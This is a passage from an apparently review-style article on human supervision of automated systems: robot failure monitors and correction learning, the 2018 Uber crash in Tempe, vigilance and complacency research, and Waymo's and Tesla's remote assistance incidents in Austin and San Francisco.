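Some measures of speed hide this trade-off. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines detection time as the average time of the first alarm, counting only failed runs in which an alarm went off, so a monitor that misses every late failure can have an excellent detection time. An early alarm is also not always useful. *RESCUE* tests this by restoring the robot to an earlier state, trying an intervention and measuring what it would still take to complete the task.

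Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), is designed to detect failures as they occur rather than warn of them in advance. It looks for erratic actions and a lack of progress. The monitor on the stove task raised its alarm a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the robot. Operators typically stopped a failing attempt about two seconds after the failure began, so the alarm probably came close to the start of the failure. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to gain more time by having a network predict the result of each proposed action before the robot carries it out.

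### Showing people the robot's next movements

Another way to gain time is to show the supervisor what the robot is about to do. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called PHIL, in which the operator wears a headset that draws the planned path of the gripper's two fingertips as coloured trails in the real workspace. If the path leads towards a mistake, the operator holds down a trigger and steers the arm by hand. The headset keeps showing what the policy would do, which helps the operator judge when to give control back.

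The robot carries out 20 actions per second and plans 30 at a time, so the trails show the next 1.5 seconds. It makes a new plan after every 10 actions, so only the first half second of each path is settled. An operator who needs a second to notice a bad path and press the trigger has at most half a second to spare, and less if the mistake appears early in the path. The preview therefore suits a slow arm above a table better than it would a fast machine.

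PHIL also changes what the robot learns from a correction. For each path the operator rejected, it trains the policy to prefer the movement the robot made instead. For a policy trained from scratch, the average success rate after five runs with corrections was 70.3% with PHIL, compared with 44.0% with HG-DAgger and corrections made without the preview. For a large pretrained policy, the rates were 76.9% and 57.8%.

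This comparison changed both the timing of the corrections and the training method, so Jiang and colleagues tested each change separately on four tasks, using policies that had started with few demonstrations. The table gives the average success rates over the four tasks, with 25 attempts at each task.

| Training method | Corrections without the preview | Corrections with the preview | Two runs with it, three without |
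|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the corrections (HG-DAgger) | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Prefer them to rejected paths (PHIL) | 31% | 54% | 12% |

Earlier corrections made little difference when a policy simply copied them, but they helped a great deal when training also used the rejected paths. However, a policy that simply copied a mixture of early and late corrections did almost as well as PHIL, while training PHIL on the same mixture ruined its results. The preview's value for training therefore depends on the training method.

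A clearer benefit of early corrections was that the robots made fewer unnecessary recoveries, such as backing up when nothing had gone wrong. Over 120 successful runs, HG-DAgger's policies did this 214 times when trained on late corrections and 21 times when trained on early ones.

These figures all describe the policy after training. Jiang and colleagues did not count the collisions, dropped objects or other mistakes that the preview prevented while people were using it. People who can see mistakes coming will probably prevent more of them, but the experiment did not test this.

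### Learning during deployment

The robots described so far usually learned from a batch of corrections after the runs were over. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes TIDE, a system that shortens this cycle by retraining a two-armed robot while it works. An operator takes over when necessary. A separate group of computers trains on the growing record and produces an updated policy after every five successful attempts. The robot switches to the new policy only between attempts, so its behaviour does not change mid-attempt.

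TIDE labels each stretch of 50 actions as human or robot and leaves out stretches that mix the two. The policy learns from both kinds, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works alone, the researchers set that input to "human" so that the policy imitates the human's behaviour more than its own earlier attempts. On a task where the robot inserts a screwdriver bit into a holder, the final policy completed 80.0% of the task's stages on average. A policy trained without the labels completed 65.0%, and one trained on only the human's actions completed 67.5%.

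Each task's session took less than an hour. For the screwdriver bit task, TIDE learned from 41 attempts totaling 21.6 minutes. People controlled the robot for 3.69% of that time, or about 48 seconds.

Gu and colleagues also tried keeping the policy fixed while they collected data for the same length of time, then training it afterwards. The final results were similar. TIDE succeeded in the same number of attempts on one task and in one or two more out of 20 on the other three. Its main advantage is that the robot can use what it learns within the same session, which could reduce the number of mistakes people have to deal with.

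The operator's share of control fell during the session, but Gu and colleagues caution that this does not isolate the effect of learning. Takeovers can become less frequent because the policy has improved or because the operator is tired or overconfident. Zhu and colleagues describe the second possibility in their model of delayed interventions, where a distracted expert responds only to critical errors or not at all. TIDE also discarded every failed attempt, so the training data omit the cases that matter most for judging supervision, those in which the operator stepped in too late to save the task.

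### When good training data means more mistakes

The two benefits can also conflict. Zhao and colleagues had an expert take over at six fixed points in a drawer-opening task and trained a copy of the same policy on each set of recordings. With equal amounts of expert data, the copies' later success depended on when the expert took over. The best moment for learning is not necessarily the safest, since a very early takeover can be safe but teach the policy little.

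In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, policies that copied human corrections did best when some of those corrections were made without the preview and so included recoveries from real errors. An operator can let a few errors happen for the sake of the data when the robot is handling a towel or a carrot, but should step in as early as possible when it is near a person's hand, even if the robot learns less as a result.

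## The 2018 Uber test car crash in Tempe

In the robot experiments, a late takeover usually led to nothing worse than a failed attempt. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an automated test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian, while the person supervising it was looking down. The ride-hailing company Uber had built the automated driving system and installed it in a Volvo XC90.

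The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat and could take full control by steering, braking or accelerating, any of which would immediately switch off the automated system. Uber's rules required operators to keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake. The most detailed account of what went wrong is the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

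### The last six seconds

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at a point without a crosswalk. It was dark, but there were street lamps. The car was travelling at about 71 km/h.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 s | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 s | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Using the laser scanner (lidar), the software reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
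| 4.2 s | Vehicle, stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle, stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and starts a one-second delay |
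| About 1 s | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 s | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | Vasquez turns the wheel, which switches off the automated system |
| 0 s | The car hits Herzberg at 63 km/h |
| 0.7 s after | Vasquez brakes |

The software detected Herzberg early but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. Herzberg was walking towards the car's path, but for about four seconds each new prediction placed her outside it. Uber's engineers had also not programmed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

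Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The delay applied if preventing a collision required the car to decelerate at more than 7 metres per second squared, or to build up its braking faster than a set limit. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the operator got no alert that the delay had begun. After the delay, the car braked if it could still prevent the collision within those limits. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

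Removing the delay alone would probably have changed little. Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Braking within those limits from the start of the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 56 km/h. The earlier failure to predict Herzberg's path mattered more. In Uber's own simulation, its September 2018 software recognised her 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before it and avoided the crash.

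### Whether an attentive operator could have stopped

The car was coming out of a long bend when its radar detected Herzberg. Drivers in a bend tend not to look beyond their own lane, so the NTSB accepted that even an attentive operator might have missed her at first. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from where it hit her. By then she was entering the next lane, and nothing blocked the operator's view.

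At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the car needed about 22 metres to stop under full braking. That left 52 metres, or 2.6 seconds, before it had to start braking. From the first radar detection, at 107 metres, it had just over 4 seconds.

The NTSB gives slightly shorter times of 1.9 and 3.5 seconds. It appears to have subtracted the whole stopping time from the time to impact, although a braking car travels less far in that time than one at constant speed. It concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

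That seems fair, though the margin was small. The 2.6 seconds available on the straight is slightly less than the 2.72 seconds that drivers in published studies took, on average, to respond to a takeover request. An operator who was already watching the road with a foot above the brake should have responded faster.

When Vasquez looked up, the car was about 18 metres from Herzberg and needed about 20 to stop, so it was too late to stop before reaching her. Earlier in the trip, the system had warned Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If she had reacted as quickly again, she could have stopped the car had an alarm sounded when the radar first detected Herzberg. The actual alarm came almost four seconds too late.

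### How the operator became the last safeguard

The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking could both detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brake unit had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own warning and braking systems active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes engaged 1.4 seconds before it. Without any response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a British track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car also either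 avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.

An operator who needed three seconds to respond would have been too late even with Volvo's warning. The automatic brake could act later than a person and still prevent most of the simulated crashes. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo to set braking priorities so the two systems could run together. The companies could have solved the technical conflict between the systems before testing.

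Uber had also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Until autumn 2017, one operator sat in the driver's seat and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, gave both jobs to the operator in the driver's seat and used the freed staff to run more cars. According to the NTSB, this removed someone who might have spotted a hazard and whose presence reminded the other operator to pay attention. The remaining operator also had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

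Each car had a camera facing the operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phone use. They dismissed nine and retrained the others. Because they checked so rarely, they probably missed other violations. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

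Anyone reviewing the recording of the crash trip would have seen within minutes that Vasquez was often looking away from the road. She had put her phone in the console before leaving, and her account streamed a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console, and did so 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, but its log recorded no interaction.

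### Probable cause and the criminal case

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures to counter their growing complacency. It attributed all three to a poor safety culture. Uber's test division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager.

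The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk as a contributing factor, and said methamphetamine may have impaired her judgement. It cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing as another factor. The state did not require companies to apply for permission before testing cars with an operator inside.

These findings do not determine legal liability. Prosecutors originally charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as Billeaud and Snow (2023) reported in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*. Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. The criminal penalty fell on the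 backup driver, although the investigation had found failures throughout the organisation.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge described the weaknesses of such a job 35 years before the crash. *Ironies of Automation* begins with a designer who considers people unreliable and automates as much as possible, leaving people with the rest. They must watch for faults and take over when one occurs, often with little support for either task.

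The first difficulty is staying attentive. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Rare faults therefore need an automatic alarm. But someone must then notice if the alarm fails, and operators watch a reliable alarm no better than a reliable machine. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

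The second difficulty is judging the machine's decisions. A company may install a computer because it can weigh more information than a person can, and do so faster. The operator then cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge argues that this task is impossible if the computer was installed because human judgement was inadequate.

An operator who takes over needs an up-to-date picture of the process as well as the skill to control it. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what was happening. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information. Automation can make this worse by compensating for a developing fault until it is beyond control. The most reliable systems may require the most operator training, because operators get so little practice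 on the job.

The Tempe crash fits only part of this argument. Vasquez did not have to check a complicated calculation, and recognising a pedestrian on a lit road takes no special knowledge of the software. Her task was possible at any moment, but hard to keep up over hundreds of uneventful kilometres. The alarm that should have compensated for lapses in her attention depended on the same software that had failed to predict Herzberg's path.

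### Attention during a long watch

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth studied how attention fades over time, using a task modelled on the work of wartime radar operators. Psychologists call this fading the vigilance decrement. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe it as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although researchers still disagree about its cause. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which people's detection of targets fell by 15% over 30 minutes of a monotonous task. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically occurs in the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15.

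The right remedy for an operator's lapses in attention depends on their cause. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes one group of theories in which monitoring is demanding and uses up mental resources. Another hypothesis is that the work provides too little stimulation. Rest would help an exhausted operator, but a bored one might need something to do.

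The television show was already playing when the trip began, and Vasquez's longest look downwards, 26.5 seconds, came about 15 minutes later. On this trip, the distraction therefore came before any decline in vigilance, although the crash happened 39 minutes after the car entered public roads, which seems to match the laboratory results. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* reports that drivers whose vigilance has declined are likely to turn to other activities, which may explain how such habits develop over many shifts.

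### Trust after uneventful trips

Complacency explains the early distraction better. The NTSB uses the term for when people monitor an automated system inadequately, typically because it rarely fails. It cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so supervisors can become less effective as a machine becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's test fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

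She spent 34% of the time looking down, which directly measures how little she monitored the car but not how much she trusted it. She may also have been bored, or confident that nobody would check. The NTSB had already found overreliance on automation in two Tesla crashes, including the 2016 collision with the white truck. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (Cabrall, Eriksson and de Winter, 2018) also cites a study of on-road video of Tesla drivers that found signs of complacency and excessive trust.

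After 73 trips without a serious crash, the operator could reasonably expect the next one to go well too, so the word "complacency" can wrongly suggest a character flaw. Her job was to handle the rare exception, and past trips gave her no practice in staying ready for it. Bruce Landsberg, the vice chairman of the NTSB, also used the word for Uber's managers, who had decided they could do without a second person in the car after testing seemed to go well.

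### Losing track of the situation

A supervisor who looks up in time may still not know what is happening, because people who are not controlling a machine lose the understanding that controlling it would give them. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment in which drivers swerved further and came closer in time to a collision after taking over from automatic steering than with manual steering. Manual steering links where drivers look with how they move their hands, and automation breaks that link.

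Takeover times also suggest that understanding the scene takes longer than reaching the controls. In one experiment in Liang and colleagues' review, younger drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Other studies in the review found that the time people need to get their hands and feet ready varies little between situations, so the drivers probably spent the additional second working out what to do. Uber's rule about hovering hands shortened the physical part of a takeover, which varies least.

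Researchers often give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this may not be enough. In the ten studies they compared, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended time budget was on average 6 seconds longer than that. By that standard, even an alarm at the first detection of Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact, would have come late for a distracted operator.

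Data from ordinary roads show that danger can also increase after a driver has taken control. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, analysed 6,206 takeovers from driver-assistance systems. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. For these cases, they calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if their speeds did not change. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before.

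Some of this delay is unavoidable, because brakes take time to stop the gap from closing even when the driver is alert. The study does not compare these drivers with people who drove manually throughout, so it cannot show how much of the delay came from being out of the loop. It does show that the moment of takeover is a poor measure of when a car becomes safe.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all public-road testing after the crash and resumed it in December 2018 on a 1.6-kilometre loop in Pittsburgh. It put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Operators could spend at most four hours per shift in the driver's seat and had to take a break after two. Uber also removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and reduced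 the maximum speed from 72 to 40 km/h.

If the chime had sounded three seconds into Vasquez's last look down, she would have had about 1.9 seconds to understand the scene and brake, which might barely have been enough. The chime's larger benefit would have come earlier, because seven of her 23 looks down in the last three minutes lasted at least three seconds. A supervisor could therefore have received several reports before Herzberg stepped into the road, but someone would still have had to read them and act quickly.

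Many cars on sale at the time checked attention more slowly, by monitoring whether the driver touched or turned the steering wheel. Cabrall and colleagues describe a Tesla warning sequence in which the car began to slow only about 30 seconds after the first message. That is too slow to protect against a six-second lapse. A camera can detect such a lapse, but it cannot detect whether someone facing the road is thinking about the road.

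Shorter shifts also help only partly. A limit of two hours without a break is better than Uber's earlier limit of four and a half, but in laboratory tasks attention declines within the first half hour. A second operator can help watch the road and discourage phone use, but that person also had to record events on the tablet, and both operators could come to trust the car too much.

Giving the operator an active task may relieve boredom, but the task must keep attention on the road, and Uber's tablet drew attention away from it. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* uses brain recordings to study a different approach, in which the car gives drivers messages about the traffic. Cabrall and colleagues found in their literature survey that around 70% or more of the studies recommended supporting the supervisor's thinking or making better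 use of information from the surroundings. Around half recommended training and incentives, or less time under automation. Fewer than about 5% recommended avoiding the supervisory role altogether.

*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea, arguing that remedies such as training, procedures and better design can also worsen the problem they are meant to solve. Uber already had a phone ban and at least three weeks of training, which included motorised dummies stepping into the road, but neither kept Vasquez watching the road.

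In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues propose adapting the warning to the driver. The car would predict how long the driver needs to take over in the current situation, then add a buffer. The buffer cannot be too long, because drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm. They call the approach promising but say it needs further study. This approach would not have saved Herzberg, because the car can only give an early warning of a danger it has predicted, and Uber's software predicted the collision only 1.2 seconds before it happened.

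The lower speed limit gave the operator more time to react without requiring closer attention. At 40 km/h, the car needs about 7 metres to stop, so an operator with the same 74-metre view has 6 seconds to react instead of 2.6. The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the attention monitoring "begin" to address the failures in oversight. Uber changed so much at once that no one could tell from its later safety record which measure helped most.

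### Crashes that operators prevent

Defenders of test drivers can reply that fatal crashes are investigated, while crashes that operators prevent usually go unnoticed. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, a situation the company's software handled poorly. The software could sometimes predict such a crossing if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, but operators very probably prevented some collisions.

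Uber's test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In two, vandals attacked a stationary car, and in one the test car struck a bent post. In the remaining case, the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, which may have prevented a worse crash. The small number of crashes caused by the test cars could reflect effective supervision, software that rarely made dangerous mistakes, or both.

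Wang and Zhou provide better evidence that drivers often act without waiting for the assistance system to disengage. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to intervene first. But the dataset contains only takeovers that happened, so it cannot show how often drivers missed a danger. Drivers may also have made some of the takeovers for comfort.

Counting the crashes that operators prevented would require estimating what the car would have done without each takeover. Uber had some of the necessary data. After every takeover, the tablet prompted the operator to label it as either potentially hazardous or a response to odd behaviour by the car. Engineers could have replayed the potentially hazardous cases in simulation and counted how many ended in a collision without the operator. The NTSB report gives no such count. The number of takeovers would be a poor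 substitute, since a company can reduce it by letting its software keep driving closer to its limits.

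## Waymo's remote agents, who answer questions but do not drive

Uber's test car had a supervisor in the driver's seat who could brake, but the robotaxis of Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carry paying passengers with nobody in that seat. When a car's software is uncertain about something, it can send a question to a remote agent, a person at a screen who may be on another continent. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that provides over 400,000 rides a week.

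The agents wait for questions from the cars instead of watching them continuously. This spares them the long, uneventful monitoring that Uber's operators had to do, but a car sends no question when its software makes a mistake with high confidence. Answers can also be wrong or late. In January 2026, an agent gave a wrong answer to a car in Austin, Texas. A month earlier, so many cars in San Francisco had requested help at once that the answers came too slowly.

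### From question to answer

Waymo explained the system in *Fleet response* (2024) and in a letter of February 2026 to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts who had asked seven companies about their remote staff. Markey's office published the replies in one file, which opens with the truck company Aurora's, Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. In Waymo's case, a request goes through these steps:

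1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as traffic cones in an odd arrangement. It slows, stops or drives on, depending on what the software judges to be safe.
2. The software sends a question, for instance which lane the cones are meant to close. The question goes to a free agent who is certified for that type of request.
3. The agent looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video.
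4. The agent answers the question, marks a lane as closed or asks the car to use a particular lane. In the most complex cases, the agent proposes a path.
5. The software checks the advice against current conditions and does all the steering, braking and accelerating. The agent moves on to the next request, which may come from any car.

Waymo says in its letter that the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds". The signal takes about 150 milliseconds each way for agents in the United States and 250 for agents in the Philippines, where about half of the agents work. Waymo says the software usually resolves its question before an agent answers.

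Waymo doesn't expect agents to prevent collisions, and when someone runs in front of a car, an agent wouldn't have time to read a question before the car reached them. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said its car braked from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h before it struck her (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*).

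A small US-based team has slightly more power. If a car has stopped in the lane of a fast road, its members can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph (about 3 km/h), with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had done this only in training.

### When the car may reject advice

According to Waymo's letter, the software can reject an agent's suggestion if it "deems it appropriate". Waymo designed the software to refuse any suggested path that is unsafe under current conditions, and tests this in every software release. *Fleet response* adds that a car may stop despite an agent's input if stopping is the safest option. In one of Waymo's videos, an agent suggests a route, but the car detects a cyclist who is about to enter it and waits until the road is clear.

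The path in that example is relatively easy to check, because the sensors can detect whether something is in the way. An answer to a factual question is much harder to check. The car asked because its software couldn't settle the question, and if the software could reliably recognise a wrong answer, it would have had little need to ask. In its letter, Waymo treats the system's exact boundaries as trade secrets, so outsiders can't tell how much weight the software gives an answer against its own estimate.

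Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks Waymo's wording hides how much the agents do. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that an agent who tells a car the colour of a traffic light performs part of the driving task, even if the car stays "in charge" of it. Waymo's distinction between advice and control is accurate about who steers. Koopman's description seems closer to the truth about a supervisor's influence on safety, since a driver who misreads a traffic light can cause a crash even while steering perfectly.

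### Remote driving at Tesla

Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025, gives its remote staff more direct power. According to Tesla's letter, they can answer requests, change a car's path, nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla argues that a remote driver can promptly move a badly placed car that would otherwise have to wait for an employee or the emergency services.

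Signal delay matters much more for Tesla's remote drivers than for Waymo's agents. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 16 km/h, a car covers 1.3 metres in that time, and almost 6 metres before the brakes engage if the remote driver needs another second to react. Tesla gave Markey no figures for its delays but said its system checks the connection quality before accepting commands. Futurism, citing reporting by *Wired*, adds that a remote driver may not have a complete picture of the car's surroundings.

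Waymo avoids these risks, but a car that cannot work out how to proceed may stand in the road until somebody drives it away. Tesla limits remote driving to 16 km/h, whereas a wrong answer from a Waymo agent can send a car off at normal speed, though its software will still brake for anything it detects. For a car already blocking a junction, slow remote driving over a good connection seems less risky. Outsiders cannot compare how often the two methods go wrong, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff step in.

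### A one-word answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children on a road with no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop. The NTSB gives this sequence of events, based on video, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

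An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car drove past before the agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same, but there was no crash.

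Until the remote agent answered, the Waymo in Austin was behaving more carefully than the people driving around it. It had stopped, and its fallback was to stay where it was while it waited. The agent's wrong answer, "No", ended that caution at once. That single label decided what the car did next, whereas one wrong label among the thousands used to train the forest drone would have changed its policy only slightly.

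Markey's office cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is justified, although the software may have worked as Waymo designed it. The lane past the bus was presumably clear, so a check for obstacles would have found none. The danger was that a child might step into the lane a moment later, and the car could have accounted for this only by treating the vehicle as an active school bus.

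Two possibilities raised in the same report, that the agent had no US driving licence and that a slow connection delayed the picture, are unlikely to explain the answer. The agent worked in Michigan, not in the Philippines, and the stop arms were still out as the car drove off, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have mattered. The NTSB has not said why the agent answered "No". The car was stationary, so the agent had far more time than the operator in Tempe, but Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which gives them a reason to answer quickly.

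### What would have caught the error

The software could have given more weight to its own evidence. It had stopped for the bus and asked about the bus's signals, so it had probably detected something that looked like them. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of such questions concern a school bus with active signals and that agents answer correctly 99% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions, 900 concern an active school bus, and agents wrongly answer "No" to 9 of them. Agents rightly answer "No" to 99 of the other 100. Of the 108 "No" answers, 9 are wrong, or one in 12.

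An agent who is right 99% of the time is therefore not reliable enough to overrule strong evidence from the sensors. A car that drove on after every "No" would pass an active school bus one time in 12. When an agent's answer contradicts sensor evidence this strong, the car should stay stopped and ask again.

Having a second agent answer the same question would help if the two made their mistakes independently. With the same figures, both would wrongly answer "No" to an active bus once in 10,000 times, and when both answered "No", they would be wrong about once in 1,100 times. But both agents would watch the same video, so glare that hid the flashing lights from one would probably hide them from the other. A second agent would protect much better against slips, such as pressing the wrong button. The published facts don't show which kind of error this was.

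The simplest protection is to make the car wait by default, because a wrong "Yes" from the agent makes it wait needlessly, while a wrong "No" may lead it to hit a child. Saunders and colleagues set their Blocker's threshold very low for the same reason. A car could wait on a "Yes" alone, and after a "No" still hold back until its own sensors show that the arms have folded or the bus has left. This would add little delay at a real school bus, which drives off once the children are aboard. If the vehicle were a parked lorry with flashing lights, the car would eventually need another way to resolve the question, such as asking a more senior agent.

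### What investigators have found since

The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the board has not determined a probable cause. It is examining a series of incidents in Austin, and later added one from 25 March 2026, when another Waymo passed a school bus while children were loading, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The final report will probably not appear before 2027. The board can only recommend changes, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, can order recalls.

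Waymo had already recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 because of a software fault that contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a school bus and then driving on. The car on 12 January behaved the same way, but after a remote agent had answered its question. A camera on the bus can't show whether the software fault or the agent's answer was the cause, and fixing the fault may not prevent incidents that follow an agent's answer.

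In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to assess whether the recall was adequate, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry is not a finding that the recall fix failed. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

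Waymo also maintains that it handles school buses better than people do. When the NTSB opened its investigation, the company's chief safety officer said the cars safely navigated thousands of encounters with school buses every week and had hit nobody in the incidents under investigation, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Koopman disputes Waymo's claim in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, where he roughly estimates that its rate of school bus violations is perhaps ten times that of human drivers. He also objects that Waymo refused when the Austin school district asked it to stop operating while school buses were running. That objection doesn't depend on his estimate. When a supervisor's answers are part of the problem, pausing service for those few hours a day removes the risk without relying on anyone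 to answer correctly.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the software sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but these requests came in a "concentrated spike". The resulting backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion.

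Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. It also said that a car that makes such a request waits until an agent has dealt with it. The fallback was to stand still, which had been the safe choice behind the school bus but blocked other traffic at a busy junction.

At a city hearing in March 2026, officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. That is roughly one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, though some stops may have happened away from those signals. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reported that 63 cars stopped in intersections. Video showed fire engines and buses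 stuck behind Waymo cars.

The city's head of emergency management testified that police had to help clear the cars from at least four intersections, and that one of her staff spent nearly an hour on hold with Waymo. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* quotes her calling this role untenable. Waymo replied that emergency workers had asked to be able to move its cars, and that it wanted to limit use of that feature as much as possible.

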